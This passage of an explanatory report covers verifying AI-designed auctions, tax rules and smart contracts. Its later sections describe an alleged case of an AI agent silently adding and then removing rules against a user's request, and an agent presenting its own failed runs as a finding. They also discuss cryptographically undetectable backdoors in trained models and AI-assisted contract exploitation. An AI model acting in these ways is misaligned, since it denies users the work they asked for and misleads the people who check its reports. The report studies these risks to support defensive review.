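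tokens available in flash loans > votes against − votes for

The tool had only the rules of the contracts and a few permitted types of transaction, and nobody had told it to look for that weakness.

Babel and colleagues estimated that reordering alone was worth about $56 million a month across three trading services in early 2021. They extrapolated this from roughly $1.5 million found in randomly chosen blocks. The estimate should be low in one respect, because it leaves out transactions the block producer might add.

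### What the search takes for granted

Nine transactions can be ordered in 362,880 ways and ten in more than 3.6 million, so the tool could try every order only in blocks of up to nine. For larger blocks, it tried 400,000 random orders. In blocks small enough to search completely, trying 1% of the orders usually found at least 70% of the profit. Sampling can therefore help estimate what an attacker might take, but it can't show that no attacker could take more.

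An upper limit proved by the tool also holds only for the contracts and transactions that the developer supplied. Block producers in the model can add transactions of specified types, with any amounts, but can't create a new contract. Babel and colleagues point out that an attacker could create one to make an existing combination of contracts unsafe, for example by automatically paying block producers for putting transactions in a favourable order.

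The calculation covers only one moment, so it can miss a participant who would earn more by waiting for a later block. It also counts only gains in the blockchain's main currency, so it leaves out anyone, such as a competitor, who wants to damage a service without making money on the blockchain.

An error in one of the paper's hand-worked examples shows why the tool is useful. In the example, from Babel and colleagues, a contract pays out on a bet if a pool ever holds more ether than tokens. They say the bet is safe as long as the ether anyone could add is no more than the gap between the two reserves. But in a constant-product pool, adding ether also takes tokens out. If the pool starts with 300 ether and 500 tokens, the gap is 200, yet adding just 100 ether leaves 400 ether and 375 tokens, and the bet pays out. A solver given the pool's formula would have found this case immediately.

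People also have to build the contract models, and a simplification can remove the incentive that matters most. Babel and colleagues' model of MakerDAO, for example, leaves out the auctions that sell collateral from weak loans and assumes that the winning bidder pays what the collateral is worth. A search based on that assumption couldn't have found the danger MakerDAO ran into in March 2020.

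## What happens when an AI system designs the mechanism?

An AI system can design a mechanism by solving an optimisation problem, training a neural network or writing a program. The method matters to anyone who checks the result because some methods rule out profitable lies exactly, while others only search for them in a sample of cases and try to make them less profitable.

### Design as an optimisation problem

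Conitzer and Sandholm proposed automated mechanism design in 2002, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*. The designer specifies the possible outcomes, the preferences each participant might have, how likely those preferences are, and a goal. A computer then finds the rule that best meets the goal among those under which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences.

Suppose a seller faces one buyer, who values an item at either 4 or 10 with equal probability. For each report, the computer has to choose a chance of sale x and a payment p:

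maximise ½ · p(4) + ½ · p(10)
subject to 4 · x(4) − p(4) ≥ 0
and 10 · x(10) − p(10) ≥ 10 · x(4) − p(4)

The first condition ensures that a low-value buyer doesn't lose by taking part. The second removes any reason for a high-value buyer to claim the low value. Two similar conditions make no difference here. The best solution sells only to a buyer who reports 10, at a price of 10, for an average revenue of 5, compared with 4 from selling to everyone at a price of 4. This solution satisfies the honesty condition exactly, but the item goes unsold half the time. A seller who cares about that has to include it in the goal.

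Conitzer and Sandholm focused on decisions without payments, such as votes. By a well-known theorem, any voting rule with at least three possible outcomes and no dictator will, for some set of preferences, let a voter gain by lying. A rule designed for one decision can avoid this problem because it only has to work for the preferences the designer listed. If a voter has a preference that isn't on the list, the rule is no longer guaranteed to keep voters from gaining by lying.

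If the rule must pick an outcome with certainty, the problem is NP-complete even with two participants, so nobody knows an efficient general method. If the rule may use lotteries, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. But the table of outcomes grows rapidly with the number of bidders. If each bidder has 100 possible bids, the table has 10,000 entries for two bidders and 10 billion for five. In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026) could use the 2002 method for only two bidders, even with a single item for sale.

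### RegretNet

*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting et al., 2017) replaced the table with a neural network called RegretNet. One part of the network takes the bids and computes each bidder's chance of winning each item, and another part sets the payments. The network's design ensures that it never sells more of an item than exists and that an honest bidder never pays more than their expected winnings are worth, but it doesn't ensure that bidding honestly is the best strategy.

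The training encourages honesty instead. For each sampled set of values, a program looks for each bidder's most profitable lie by repeatedly nudging the bid in whichever direction raises that bidder's surplus. It then adjusts the network to lower this total:

−revenue + λ × regret + (ρ/2) × regret²

The penalty for regret is set by two numbers, λ and ρ, which increase during training. Their starting values and how fast they increase control how much regret the designer accepts in exchange for revenue (*Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, 2022).

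RegretNet came close to the best possible revenue in nearly all the cases where theorists had already found it. It also produced auctions for cases nobody had solved, such as two bidders and two items. In some tests its revenue was slightly higher than any incentive-compatible auction could achieve.

That surplus revenue is a warning sign, because researchers calculate revenue as if everyone bid honestly. By the same method, a first-price auction would earn 10 from Ann, although she would really bid just over 6. Guo and colleagues say RegretNet's violations inflated its revenue. When they enforced honesty on a version of it, older auctions designed by hand sometimes earned more than it did.

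### What an average can hide

Researchers usually report a network's average regret. Suppose they sample 1,000 cases and find a regret of 1 in one case and 0 in the rest. The average is only 0.001, but a bidder whose values put them in the bad case every day can gain 1 every day. If one case in a thousand is bad, a new sample of 1,000 will contain no bad cases about 37% of the time. A checker should therefore ask for the largest regret and the cases in which it occurs.

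Each sampled regret can also be too low, because the program has to find the most profitable lie. If it finds a less profitable one, it underestimates how much a bidder could gain. According to *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret Towards Reliable Regret Estimation* (2026), the estimates depend heavily on how many starting points the search uses, how many steps it takes and how large those steps are. A designer who searches less thoroughly gets a lower figure for the same auction.

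### Certified bounds

Curry, Goldstein and colleagues replaced the search for profitable lies with an exact calculation in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020). They used networks built from simple units, each of which outputs either zero or its input. Once we fix which units output zero, the whole network is a linear formula. A solver can therefore use a yes-or-no variable for whether each unit outputs zero, and find the bid that gives a bidder the highest surplus of all possible bids.

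RegretNet contains curved functions that don't fit this method, so Curry and colleagues replaced them with functions made of straight pieces. The payment rule was harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the bid. The solver could handle this, but slowly. Their other option was to remove the built-in limit on payments and penalise overcharging during training. That made the calculation easier, but the mechanism then charged somebody slightly too much in about 5% of the sampled cases.

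These are the averages for one bidder and two items, each worth between 0 and 1 to the bidder:

| Network | Revenue | Regret found by search | Certified regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment limit built in | 0.593 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| Payment limit built in, trained for faster checking | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Payment limit learned, trained for faster checking | 0.568 | 0.009 | 0.011 |

The best incentive-compatible auction earns 0.55 here, so some of the revenue from all three networks comes from imperfect incentives. Across all the main tests, the ordinary search found between 53% and 84% of the certified regret. A few cases had a regret of about 0.1, many times the average.

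Each certificate covers every lie that one bidder could tell, but for only one set of true values, so certifying 1,000 sets doesn't guarantee anything about another. The calculation also slows down as the auction grows. With two bidders, each certificate took between 2 and 17 seconds for two items and 161 seconds for three. At 161 seconds each, certifying both bidders for 1,000 sets would take nearly four days on the desktop processor used in the tests.

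For single-item auctions, Guo and colleagues use a solver to check all values and all bids at once. Their network decides only who wins, and the payments follow from Myerson's formula. The solver therefore only has to look for one kind of fault, a bidder who wins with some bid but loses with a higher one. If it finds an example, they train the network on it and check again. If faults remain, a final step raises the winner's price to a level above which that bidder always wins.

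The tests used 65 distributions in which the bidders' values are related, as they might be for a painting that several people hope to resell. In the main tests, with two bidders, the method's average revenue was 0.26% below an upper limit for auctions in which bidders gain nothing by lying about their values. Revenue was 2.7% below that limit for a version of RegretNet changed to remove all incentive to lie, and 4.2% below it for a second-price auction with the best minimum price. With five bidders, the method's shortfall was 0.87%. The networks have to be tiny for the solver to finish, and Myerson's shortcut doesn't cover bidders who want several different items, the case RegretNet was mainly designed for.

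### Rules that reward honesty whatever the training does

A designer can also restrict the search to rules that are always incentive compatible. One such family, affine maximiser auctions, modifies the VCG mechanism by giving each bidder a weight and each outcome a bonus. The auction chooses the outcome with the highest

bonus + sum of (weight × reported value) over all bidders

Suppose Ben's bids count 1.5 times. His bid of 6 counts as 9, so Ann still wins with 10 but pays 9 instead of 6. Neither can gain by lying. But if Ann valued the item at 8, Ben would win and pay 5.33, even though Ann values it more. The seller trades some efficiency for revenue, and training only has to find weights and bonuses that make the trade worthwhile on average.

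*DiffAuction* (2026) uses this family to sell advertising space in AI-generated images. The platform learns the weights and bonuses and fixes them before bidding starts. Otherwise, it could set Ben's weight after seeing Ann's bid and charge her almost her full bid. Retraining can cause a slower version of the same problem. If the platform uses this month's bids to set next month's weights, advertisers may have a reason to bid low now, even though each separate auction rewards honest bidding.

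These guarantees restrict what the designer can build. Curry and colleagues mention two older networks that reward honesty by construction, but one works only for a single bidder and the other only for a single item. Guo and colleagues tested newer networks of this kind, which earned less than a second-price auction with the best minimum price on the distributions tested.

### Taxes for simulated workers

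A tax system is also a mechanism, but nobody can list every way people might respond to one. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, therefore trained two learning systems. One controls simulated workers who try to do well for themselves. The other, the planner, sets tax rates to improve a social goal, such as a good combination of equality and productivity. In the 2020 version of the paper, the planner chose rates in increments of 5 percentage points at the start of each tax period, and the simulation collected the tax 100 time steps later.

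In very simple economies, the planner found the tax that economic theory recommends, which is good evidence that the training works there. In more complex ones, its taxes did better than the standard tax systems they were compared with, even though the simulated workers learned to game them.

The workers' gaming shows that a simulation can expose loopholes nobody programmed it to look for. But a tax can look good because the simulated workers are bad at avoiding it, just as an auction looks good when the search for lies is weak. The workers can also use only the actions that the programmers gave them. If they can't move income abroad or lobby for an exemption, the simulation can't show what happens when people do.

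The 2020 project also ran experiments with human players, who had two minutes to read a tutorial. These players can react in ways that simulated workers don't, but their behavior can't show how people would respond to a real tax after years of practice and paid advice.

### A rule that people voted for

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) tested an AI-designed rule for dividing money in an online game. Players received some money and chose how much to put into a shared fund. The fund grew, and a rule divided it among the players. They played under the AI system's rule and under one designed by people, then voted for the one they preferred. The AI system's goal was to win a majority of the votes.

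Suppose four players contribute to a fund that grows by 60%. If the rule splits the fund equally, a player who puts in 1 coin gets back only 0.40 from it, so keeping the coin pays better. If the rule splits the fund in proportion to contributions, the same coin returns 1.60. *Deep mechanism design* reports that human players given equal amounts soon contributed everything under the proportional rule, while contributions fell steeply under the equal split.

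Unequal starting amounts make the choice harder. Say one player has 10 coins and the other three have 2 each. If everyone contributes everything, the proportional rule pays 16 to the richest player and 3.2 to each of the others, so the gap grows from 8 coins to 12.8. An equal split pays everyone 6.4, but then the richest player would do better by keeping the 10 coins. The AI system found a compromise that reduced the initial inequality and penalised players who contributed little, and the compromise won the vote.

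Using votes as the goal means the designer doesn't have to define fairness, but it gives a minority little protection. In the unequal game, three players can outvote the fourth, and training for votes alone doesn't penalise a rule for treating the fourth badly unless the rule also makes the others worse off. A majority can also prefer a rule without understanding how somebody could exploit it, so winning a vote is no evidence that a rule has low regret.

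### Mechanisms written as code

Neural networks are hard for people to read, so some researchers have language models write mechanisms as ordinary programs. In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025) leave one function blank, such as the one that picks a winner. A model fills it in, software scores the result on random bids, and the model combines or changes the better attempts. A step written by people corrects each rule before it is scored. For a single-item auction, this step raises the winner's price until any bid the winner could have made above that price would also have won, so the incentive guarantee doesn't depend on the model.

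GPT-3.5-Turbo started from a function that always returned 0 and arrived at Myerson's formula for the best single-item auction after about 200 rounds. Stronger models produced the formula within two rounds and identified it as Myerson's, so they were recalling a known answer. GPT-4o recalled it only when the instructions began by calling it an expert in mechanism design, and otherwise had to search as GPT-3.5-Turbo did.

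The method also improved on a known, hand-designed rule for refunding VCG payments. When a group shares items and there is no seller, the members want their payments back, but the refunds must not reward lying or exceed what the group paid in. In a test with four people and two items, payments averaged 0.8. The hand-designed rule returned 0.494 on average, the model-written rule returned 0.584, and a neural network returned 0.625. Liu and colleagues accept a smaller refund than the neural network's in exchange for code that people can read.

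*Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) restricts the model further, to a small language for writing hospital rules. It scores each policy by simulating how providers respond, and it limits how much a policy may harm safety and access. A small language leaves fewer strange rules for a reviewer to consider, but the scores depend on the simulated providers, just as the AI Economist's scores depended on its simulated workers.

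Models can also test mechanisms that people designed. In one old trading rule, a coin toss decides whether the buyer or the seller names a take-it-or-leave-it price. *A New Lower Bound for the Random Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) used Google's AlphaEvolve to look for values that make this rule perform badly. In AlphaEvolve, a model rewrites programs to raise a score. The search found a case where the best possible gains from trade are 2.0749 times what the rule achieves, up from the previous record of about 2.02. The case includes a wavy mathematical function that people would be unlikely to try, but a person can check the result by calculation.

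### Are readable rules easier to check?

In the best example, *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Thach, Liu and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote rules for placing facilities, such as clinics, along a road after residents report where they live. Each resident wants a clinic nearby and may lie to get one. Some residents count for more than others when the rule adds up distances. Software tried 10 lies per resident in each of 1,000 cases and penalised any rule under which a lie helped the resident who told it.

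For five residents and two clinics, one model-written rule had no measured regret and a lower average distance than any of the truthful rules it was compared with. The model described it as a "hybrid mechanism that combines elements of clustering and optimization", from which a reviewer can learn almost nothing. The code is more informative, because it shows that the rule splits the residents into a left and a right half and puts a clinic at the weighted middle of each.

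Thach and colleagues read the code and found a case with six residents in which one of them gains by lying. The residents live at points 0, 1, 10, 11, 12 and 13 on the road, and the first three count five times as much as the others. If everyone is honest, the clinics go to 1 and 12, so the resident at 10 travels 2. If that resident claims to live at 11.5, they join the right half, where their greater weight moves the clinic to 11.5, and they travel only 1.5.

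Readable code did help, because people would struggle to find this fault in a neural network's weights. But people can also misread code. Thach and colleagues argue that the rule is honest for five residents because it always puts the clinics at the first and fourth homes along the road. This doesn't fit their own results, in which the rule had an average distance of 0.052 and the best rule that always uses fixed places in the line had 0.081. The rule more likely does better because the resident with the largest weight always gets a clinic. It may still be honest for five residents, but the published argument doesn't prove it.

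Short code can also depend on the code around it. One rule in Liu and colleagues' study seemed to be a plain auction with a minimum price of 0.5, and it picked the same winners. But it earned more because the correction step set different prices. Anyone who read only the model's few lines would have misjudged what bidders pay.

In *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to make a trained network's internal calculations readable. They split the calculations into 512 features and had a model describe when each one is active. In a separate session, the same model used the descriptions to predict activity. When it predicted that a feature was active, it was right 63% of the time, in a test where about half the cases were active. The researchers then strengthened or weakened features and measured how the auction changed. Of the 165 features with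 a steady effect on results such as revenue, strengthening 26 clearly raised the estimated regret and strengthening 17 lowered it. This can show a designer where incentives go wrong, but the regret estimates still come from a search that may miss a bidder's most profitable lie.

A proof would settle the question for a given rule, and models can now write many of these proofs. Formalizing one of the papers in Garg's Lean library revealed that a published formula was apparently missing a factor of 2, but the library lists none of that paper's 42 formal statements as reviewed by a person. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) compares three ways of using Claude Opus 4.8 to prove results about a grading system that students can manipulate, and the output that looked most finished had been checked the least. This was a single example run by one person, but it is a good reason to ask how a proof was checked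 rather than rely on how well it reads.

### An AI-designed auction in real use

At least one learned auction has run on a real platform. In *Deterministic-Allocation and Anonymous Joint Advertising in E-commerce Platforms*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe JTransNet, a neural network they built for an unnamed online marketplace. Several of them work at the Chinese company Meituan. Shops and brands bid together for advertising slots, and the network decides which pairs appear and what each side pays. The researchers deployed it on the marketplace and report that it substantially raised revenue in live tests.

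JTransNet is only approximately incentive compatible. On the platform's past auctions, it earned 1.0% to 1.8% more than an affine maximiser auction, in which bidders can't gain by lying. The difference was 0.3 to 0.6 on revenue of about 31. Zhang and colleagues report that regret, the most a bidder could gain by lying, averages below 0.13 per bidder. With 20 bidders, the total could be almost 2.6, so this bound is too loose to show that the extra revenue would remain if advertisers learned to lie well.

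The regret estimate came from trying 30 multiples of each bid, from 0 to 1.45 times its size. The true regret could be higher if the best lie falls between two of these multiples. The records also contain bids rather than true values, so if advertisers were already bidding below their values under the old auction, the calculation started from the wrong numbers.

The live tests avoid some of these problems because they measured what advertisers actually paid. But advertisers may need time to discover how to exploit a new auction, especially if they can't see its rules, so an early gain may not last. The platform could keep a small share of its traffic on the affine maximiser auction and check whether JTransNet's advantage shrinks as advertisers gain experience.

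## Could an AI designer hide an advantage that reviewers miss?

An AI designer could probably hide an advantage that reviewers miss, though there seems to be no confirmed case of an AI system doing this on purpose in a contract or auction. People have hidden traps in contracts whose code anyone could read. Cryptographers have also proved that whoever trains certain kinds of model can leave a weakness in them that no practical test will find. The most useful checks therefore work even if the designer is dishonest.

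### Error, side effect or intent

An AI system may give someone an unfair advantage by mistake, for example by leaving out a check on withdrawals. The advantage may also be a side effect of the goal people gave the system, or the system may add it deliberately without disclosing it.

Some people fear that an AI designer of contracts or markets could deliberately hide an advantage, but researchers have not yet seen this happen. They have seen mistakes, since generated contracts often leave out conditions that their specifications require. They have also seen side effects of how a system was trained. RegretNet earned more than any incentive-compatible auction could because its training let bidders profit from some lies in exchange for higher revenue.

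How developers should respond to a hidden advantage depends on its cause. They can fix a mistake where they find it, but a side effect of the AI system's goal is likely to return the next time they use the system unless they change that goal. If the system hid the advantage on purpose, they also have reason to distrust its explanations and tests.

These causes can be hard to tell apart. In November 2026 Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating platform Keeper, accused Claude of having "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" and of sabotaging a model that estimates IQ. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes a log Kozloski posted in which the agent apparently agreed to add a rule, then removed it without reporting the change. A spokesperson for Anthropic denied sabotage and said some such reports looked like "overcaution",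 in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it made for itself during a long task.

Nobody has settled which account is right. If the log is genuine, the platform's owner got a different matching rule from the one he asked for. Comparing the finished rule with his request would have exposed the change, even if nobody knew why it was made.

The intention can also come from the company that trains the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the documentation that some safeguards would limit the model's effectiveness in ways users couldn't see. AI researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The complaints concerned AI research, not contracts, but a user who looked only at the model's answers might not have known they were deliberately worse.

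### Traps that people built

A person could also ask a model to write a dishonest contract, and people were writing such contracts by hand long before that was possible. One kind is the honeypot, which seems to have a flaw that lets anyone take its money. To exploit the apparent flaw, the victim first has to send some ether, which the contract then keeps.

In *The Art of The Scam*, Ferreira Torres, Steichen and State (2019) carried out the first systematic study of honeypots. They collected 24 known examples, sorted them into eight kinds and built a tool that uses symbolic execution to look for signs of each kind. They ran it on the roughly 2 million contracts deployed on Ethereum up to October 2018. Most were copies, leaving 151,935 distinct programs to analyse. The tool flagged 460 of these programs, which accounted for 690 contracts.

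The researchers found public source code for 323 of the flagged programs and read it by hand. They confirmed that 282 (87%) were honeypots. These had caught 240 victims and earned their creators about $90,000. Only about 37% caught anyone. Most of those caught one person, though one caught 97.

The sums are small, but many of the victims must have thought they understood the code well enough to exploit it. Public source code helped lure them. It was available for 70% of the flagged programs, but for at most about a third of all distinct programs (Ferreira Torres and colleagues say that only 50,000 contracts had published source). Publishing the code is therefore weak evidence that its author is honest.

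The 87% is the share of the tool's warnings that were right. It doesn't measure how many honeypots the tool missed, and the tool can't recognise a kind that isn't on its list. *A Data Science Approach for Honeypot Detection in Ethereum* (2019) instead proposes training a classifier on data about contracts and their transactions. This might catch some traps that no written rule describes, but it is less useful before release, when a contract has no transactions to learn from.

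### Powers that the owner keeps

Code that openly gives an owner enough power can serve the same purpose as a disguised trap. Contracts often let an owner pause withdrawals, create new shares or replace the code. These powers have honest uses, such as stopping an attack or repairing a bug, so a reader may take them for ordinary maintenance.

Some contracts let the owner take deposits without calling any function named "withdraw". Suppose a pool holds $5 million and has issued 1 million shares. If the owner creates 9 million more for free, they hold 90% of the shares and can claim $4.5 million. A reviewer who checked only the withdrawal function would find that it pays every shareholder correctly.

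A limit on what the owner can do protects depositors from both a dishonest owner and a thief who steals the owner's key, so reviewers don't have to decide whether the owner is honest. Security firms disagree about how much money is lost to stolen keys. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) attributes 88.3% of the $764 million stolen in that quarter to compromised keys and signing systems. TRM Labs and Blockaid also attribute most of the losses in the first half of 2026 to stolen keys and other operational failures. But Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* (2026) attributes $713 million of that half-year's losses to vulnerable contracts, more than the $630 million it attributes to social engineering.

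### A backdoor that no practical test can find

A reviewer can at least see each power written down in a contract, but a neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, most of which mean nothing on their own. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor in it that reviewers cannot feasibly detect.

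Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, here a model that decides whether to approve a loan. The company returns a classifier that is as accurate as the bank asked for but contains a backdoor. Anyone with the company's secret key can make a tiny change to any application so that the classifier approves it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two results about whether the bank could find out:

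| What the bank can examine | Which classifiers the result covers | What the proof assumes | What the bank can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answers to inputs it chooses | Any | Secure digital signatures exist | Find even one input on which the backdoored and clean versions differ |
| The whole model and its training data | Those trained by two particular methods, both fairly simple | Certain mathematical problems are hard, such as some involving lattices | Tell whether there is a backdoor much better than by guessing |

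Both results apply to banks with realistic computing power, since a bank with unlimited time could find the backdoor by trying everything. The cryptographic assumptions are standard, and Ethereum relies on digital signatures to authorise transactions. The second result is more surprising because the company can plant the backdoor even when it uses the agreed training method on the agreed data.

This result shows that such a backdoor is possible, not that anyone has planted one in a model in use or that a model would plant one unprompted.

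### Why this matters more for a neural auction

An auction network also makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether Ann wins with a given bid. A backdoor might let an insider win cheaply by changing a bid by a fraction of a cent. This extends the argument of Goldwasser and colleagues, who discuss classifiers but not auctions. Their second result doesn't cover networks like RegretNet. But advertisers bidding in an auction like JTransNet's can usually see only the outcomes of their own bids, so they have even less information than the bank has in the first result.

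A bid that used the backdoor would be a profitable lie, so it would count as regret. But the average regret would hardly change, because almost no ordinary bid would trigger the backdoor. A search that nudges bids towards a higher surplus would probably miss it too. An exact calculation over every possible bid would find it if the solver finished, but the solvers described earlier could handle only small networks. The theorem is a reason to doubt that faster solvers will always overcome this limit.

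Short, readable code gives a dishonest designer fewer places to hide an advantage. If a second-price auction contains a condition on the last digits of a bid, a reviewer can see it and ask what it is for, and a prover can check whether the highest bidder wins in every case. Readers can still miss things, as they did with the honeypots. An affine maximiser auction falls in between. Its weights and bonuses may come from training, but a reviewer can see from the list of weights that Ben's bids count 1.5 times.

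Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss defences that don't require detecting the backdoor:

- The company could prove that it carried out the agreed training correctly, using random numbers it didn't choose. This takes much more computation, and it doesn't help much when the customer is also paying the company to decide how to train the model.
- The customer could train the model a little further in the hope of disrupting the backdoor. The researchers show that some backdoors survive this.
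- The customer could add random noise to every input. This works only if the customer knows roughly how large a change the backdoor needs. In an auction, noise could also change who wins and what they pay.

Backdoors planted by tampering with the training data are probably easier to find. Goldwasser and colleagues think existing statistical defences would be likely to expose them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) also distinguishes them from cryptographic backdoors, and it cites Goldwasser's later work with three other researchers (2025) on removing backdoors without detecting them first.

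### Limits that hold for everyone, including the author

A proof about what a contract can do holds whatever its author wanted. For a savings contract, depositors might ask for proofs of these limits:

1. Nobody except a depositor, or someone the depositor has authorised, can reduce that depositor's share of the assets.
2. A depositor who asks for their money gets it within one day, whatever the owner does.
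3. Any change to the code, the price oracle or these limits takes effect only after seven days, and nobody can shorten the wait.

"Nobody" has to include the owner, the author and any contract they control. The first limit would rule out the 9 million free shares, because creating them shrinks everybody else's share. Depositors also need the second limit, because a honeypot could satisfy the first by continuing to record what it owes the victim without ever paying. The third limit covers indirect powers, such as the one the attacker used to loosen Drift's withdrawal protections.

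The second limit is usually the hardest to prove, because a prover has to show that a payment will succeed, not only that nothing bad happens. The limit may also be too strict for some designs. A lending contract that has lent out most of its deposits can't repay everyone in a day, so its developers would have to promise something weaker, such as repaying people in the order they asked.

The people who stand to lose money, or an auditor working for them, should write the limits, because a dishonest author could leave out the one that matters.

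### Is it the same program?

These proofs help only if the contract holding the money is the one somebody checked. Etherscan, a website for looking up contracts and transactions on Ethereum, lets developers publish their source code and confirms that it compiles to the bytecode at the contract's address. Anyone with the right compiler version and settings can repeat the comparison.

A match shows that the readable code corresponds to the running program, but not that the code is fair. If the contract is a proxy, users also need a match for the logic contract it points to, and a new one after each upgrade. When a platform runs a neural auction on its own computers, bidders can't make a similar check unless the platform publishes the network and some way to confirm that it used that network.

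Some projects keep their source code private to hinder attackers, but this protection seems to be getting weaker. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis found that thieves took at least $36.7 million in six months from services whose contracts had no verified public source code, according to BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says*. Chainalysis links this to AI systems that can search bytecode for flaws faster than people.

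Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* says the count covers five services. One of them, Truebit, lost $26.2 million in January 2026, about 71% of the total (The Record reports $26.44 million). Two Claude models exploited Truebit's contract, among others, in Anthropic's tests, which makes it plausible that the thief used AI but doesn't show it.

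Chainalysis's total is about 5% of Beosin's figure for losses from contract flaws in the first half of 2026, and about 17% of the much lower figure that TRM Labs' count implies, though the periods may not match exactly. Nobody has reported how much money contracts with private source code held, so we can't tell whether they are riskier than others. The thieves were outsiders, so these cases aren't evidence that any author hid an advantage. Private source code evidently doesn't keep thieves out, but it does prevent users from checking for a hidden advantage.

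### What simplicity costs

A simple design makes all of these checks easier. A contract with five on-off settings has 32 possible configurations, while one with fifteen has 32,768. Reviewers can also ask the designer to justify every special case and remove any that nobody can explain. This works against both mistakes and hidden advantages, and nobody has to accuse the designer of anything.

A simple rule may work less well, however. For example, the neural network JTransNet earned up to 1.8% more than an affine maximiser auction on past data. For a gain this small, the simpler rule seems the better choice unless the platform has a good way to check the network.

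### Can one AI system check another?

People can't read everything that AI systems write, so they will often ask another AI system to review it. This helps less if the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the designer or as other reviewers. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of flaws. If their misses are independent, only 9% of flaws will get past both. If the second reviewer misses two-thirds of the flaws the first one missed, 20% will get past both.

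Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On a leaderboard of 349 models, where questions had more answer choices, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% from guessing. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them, so using a reviewer model from a different company may help less than hoped.

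Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another. A grader marked a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer, so it overrated weaker models. It underrated stronger models because it couldn't recognise correct answers to questions it got wrong. A weaker model reviewing a stronger one's contract might therefore raise false alarms as well as miss mistakes that both models make. However, these tests used exam questions and job applications, so the same percentages may not apply to code review.

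Taking a majority vote among AI reviewers doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to pick out the right answer without already knowing it. Contract reviewers can sometimes test a claimed attack by running it on a copy of the contract, so they should investigate a possible attack even if only one model reports it.

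Models can also misjudge their own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard expected of employees on tasks from the real work of staff at Epoch AI, a research group. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. If a model has the same bias when comparing its own auction rule with a person's, it may choose the worse rule without any intent to deceive.

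*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a related mistake from an earlier round of the same project. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a limit on text length that was too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An agent testing a contract could similarly report that an attack failed because the contract is safe, when it failed because the agent set up the test wrongly.

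Reviewers can reduce some of these problems by hiding who wrote each design and by withholding the designer's explanation until the reviewing model has reached its own view. A model may still favour work that resembles its own, so a person should compare the finalists against the original request and rerun at least some of the failed attacks to confirm that they tested what the agent said they did.
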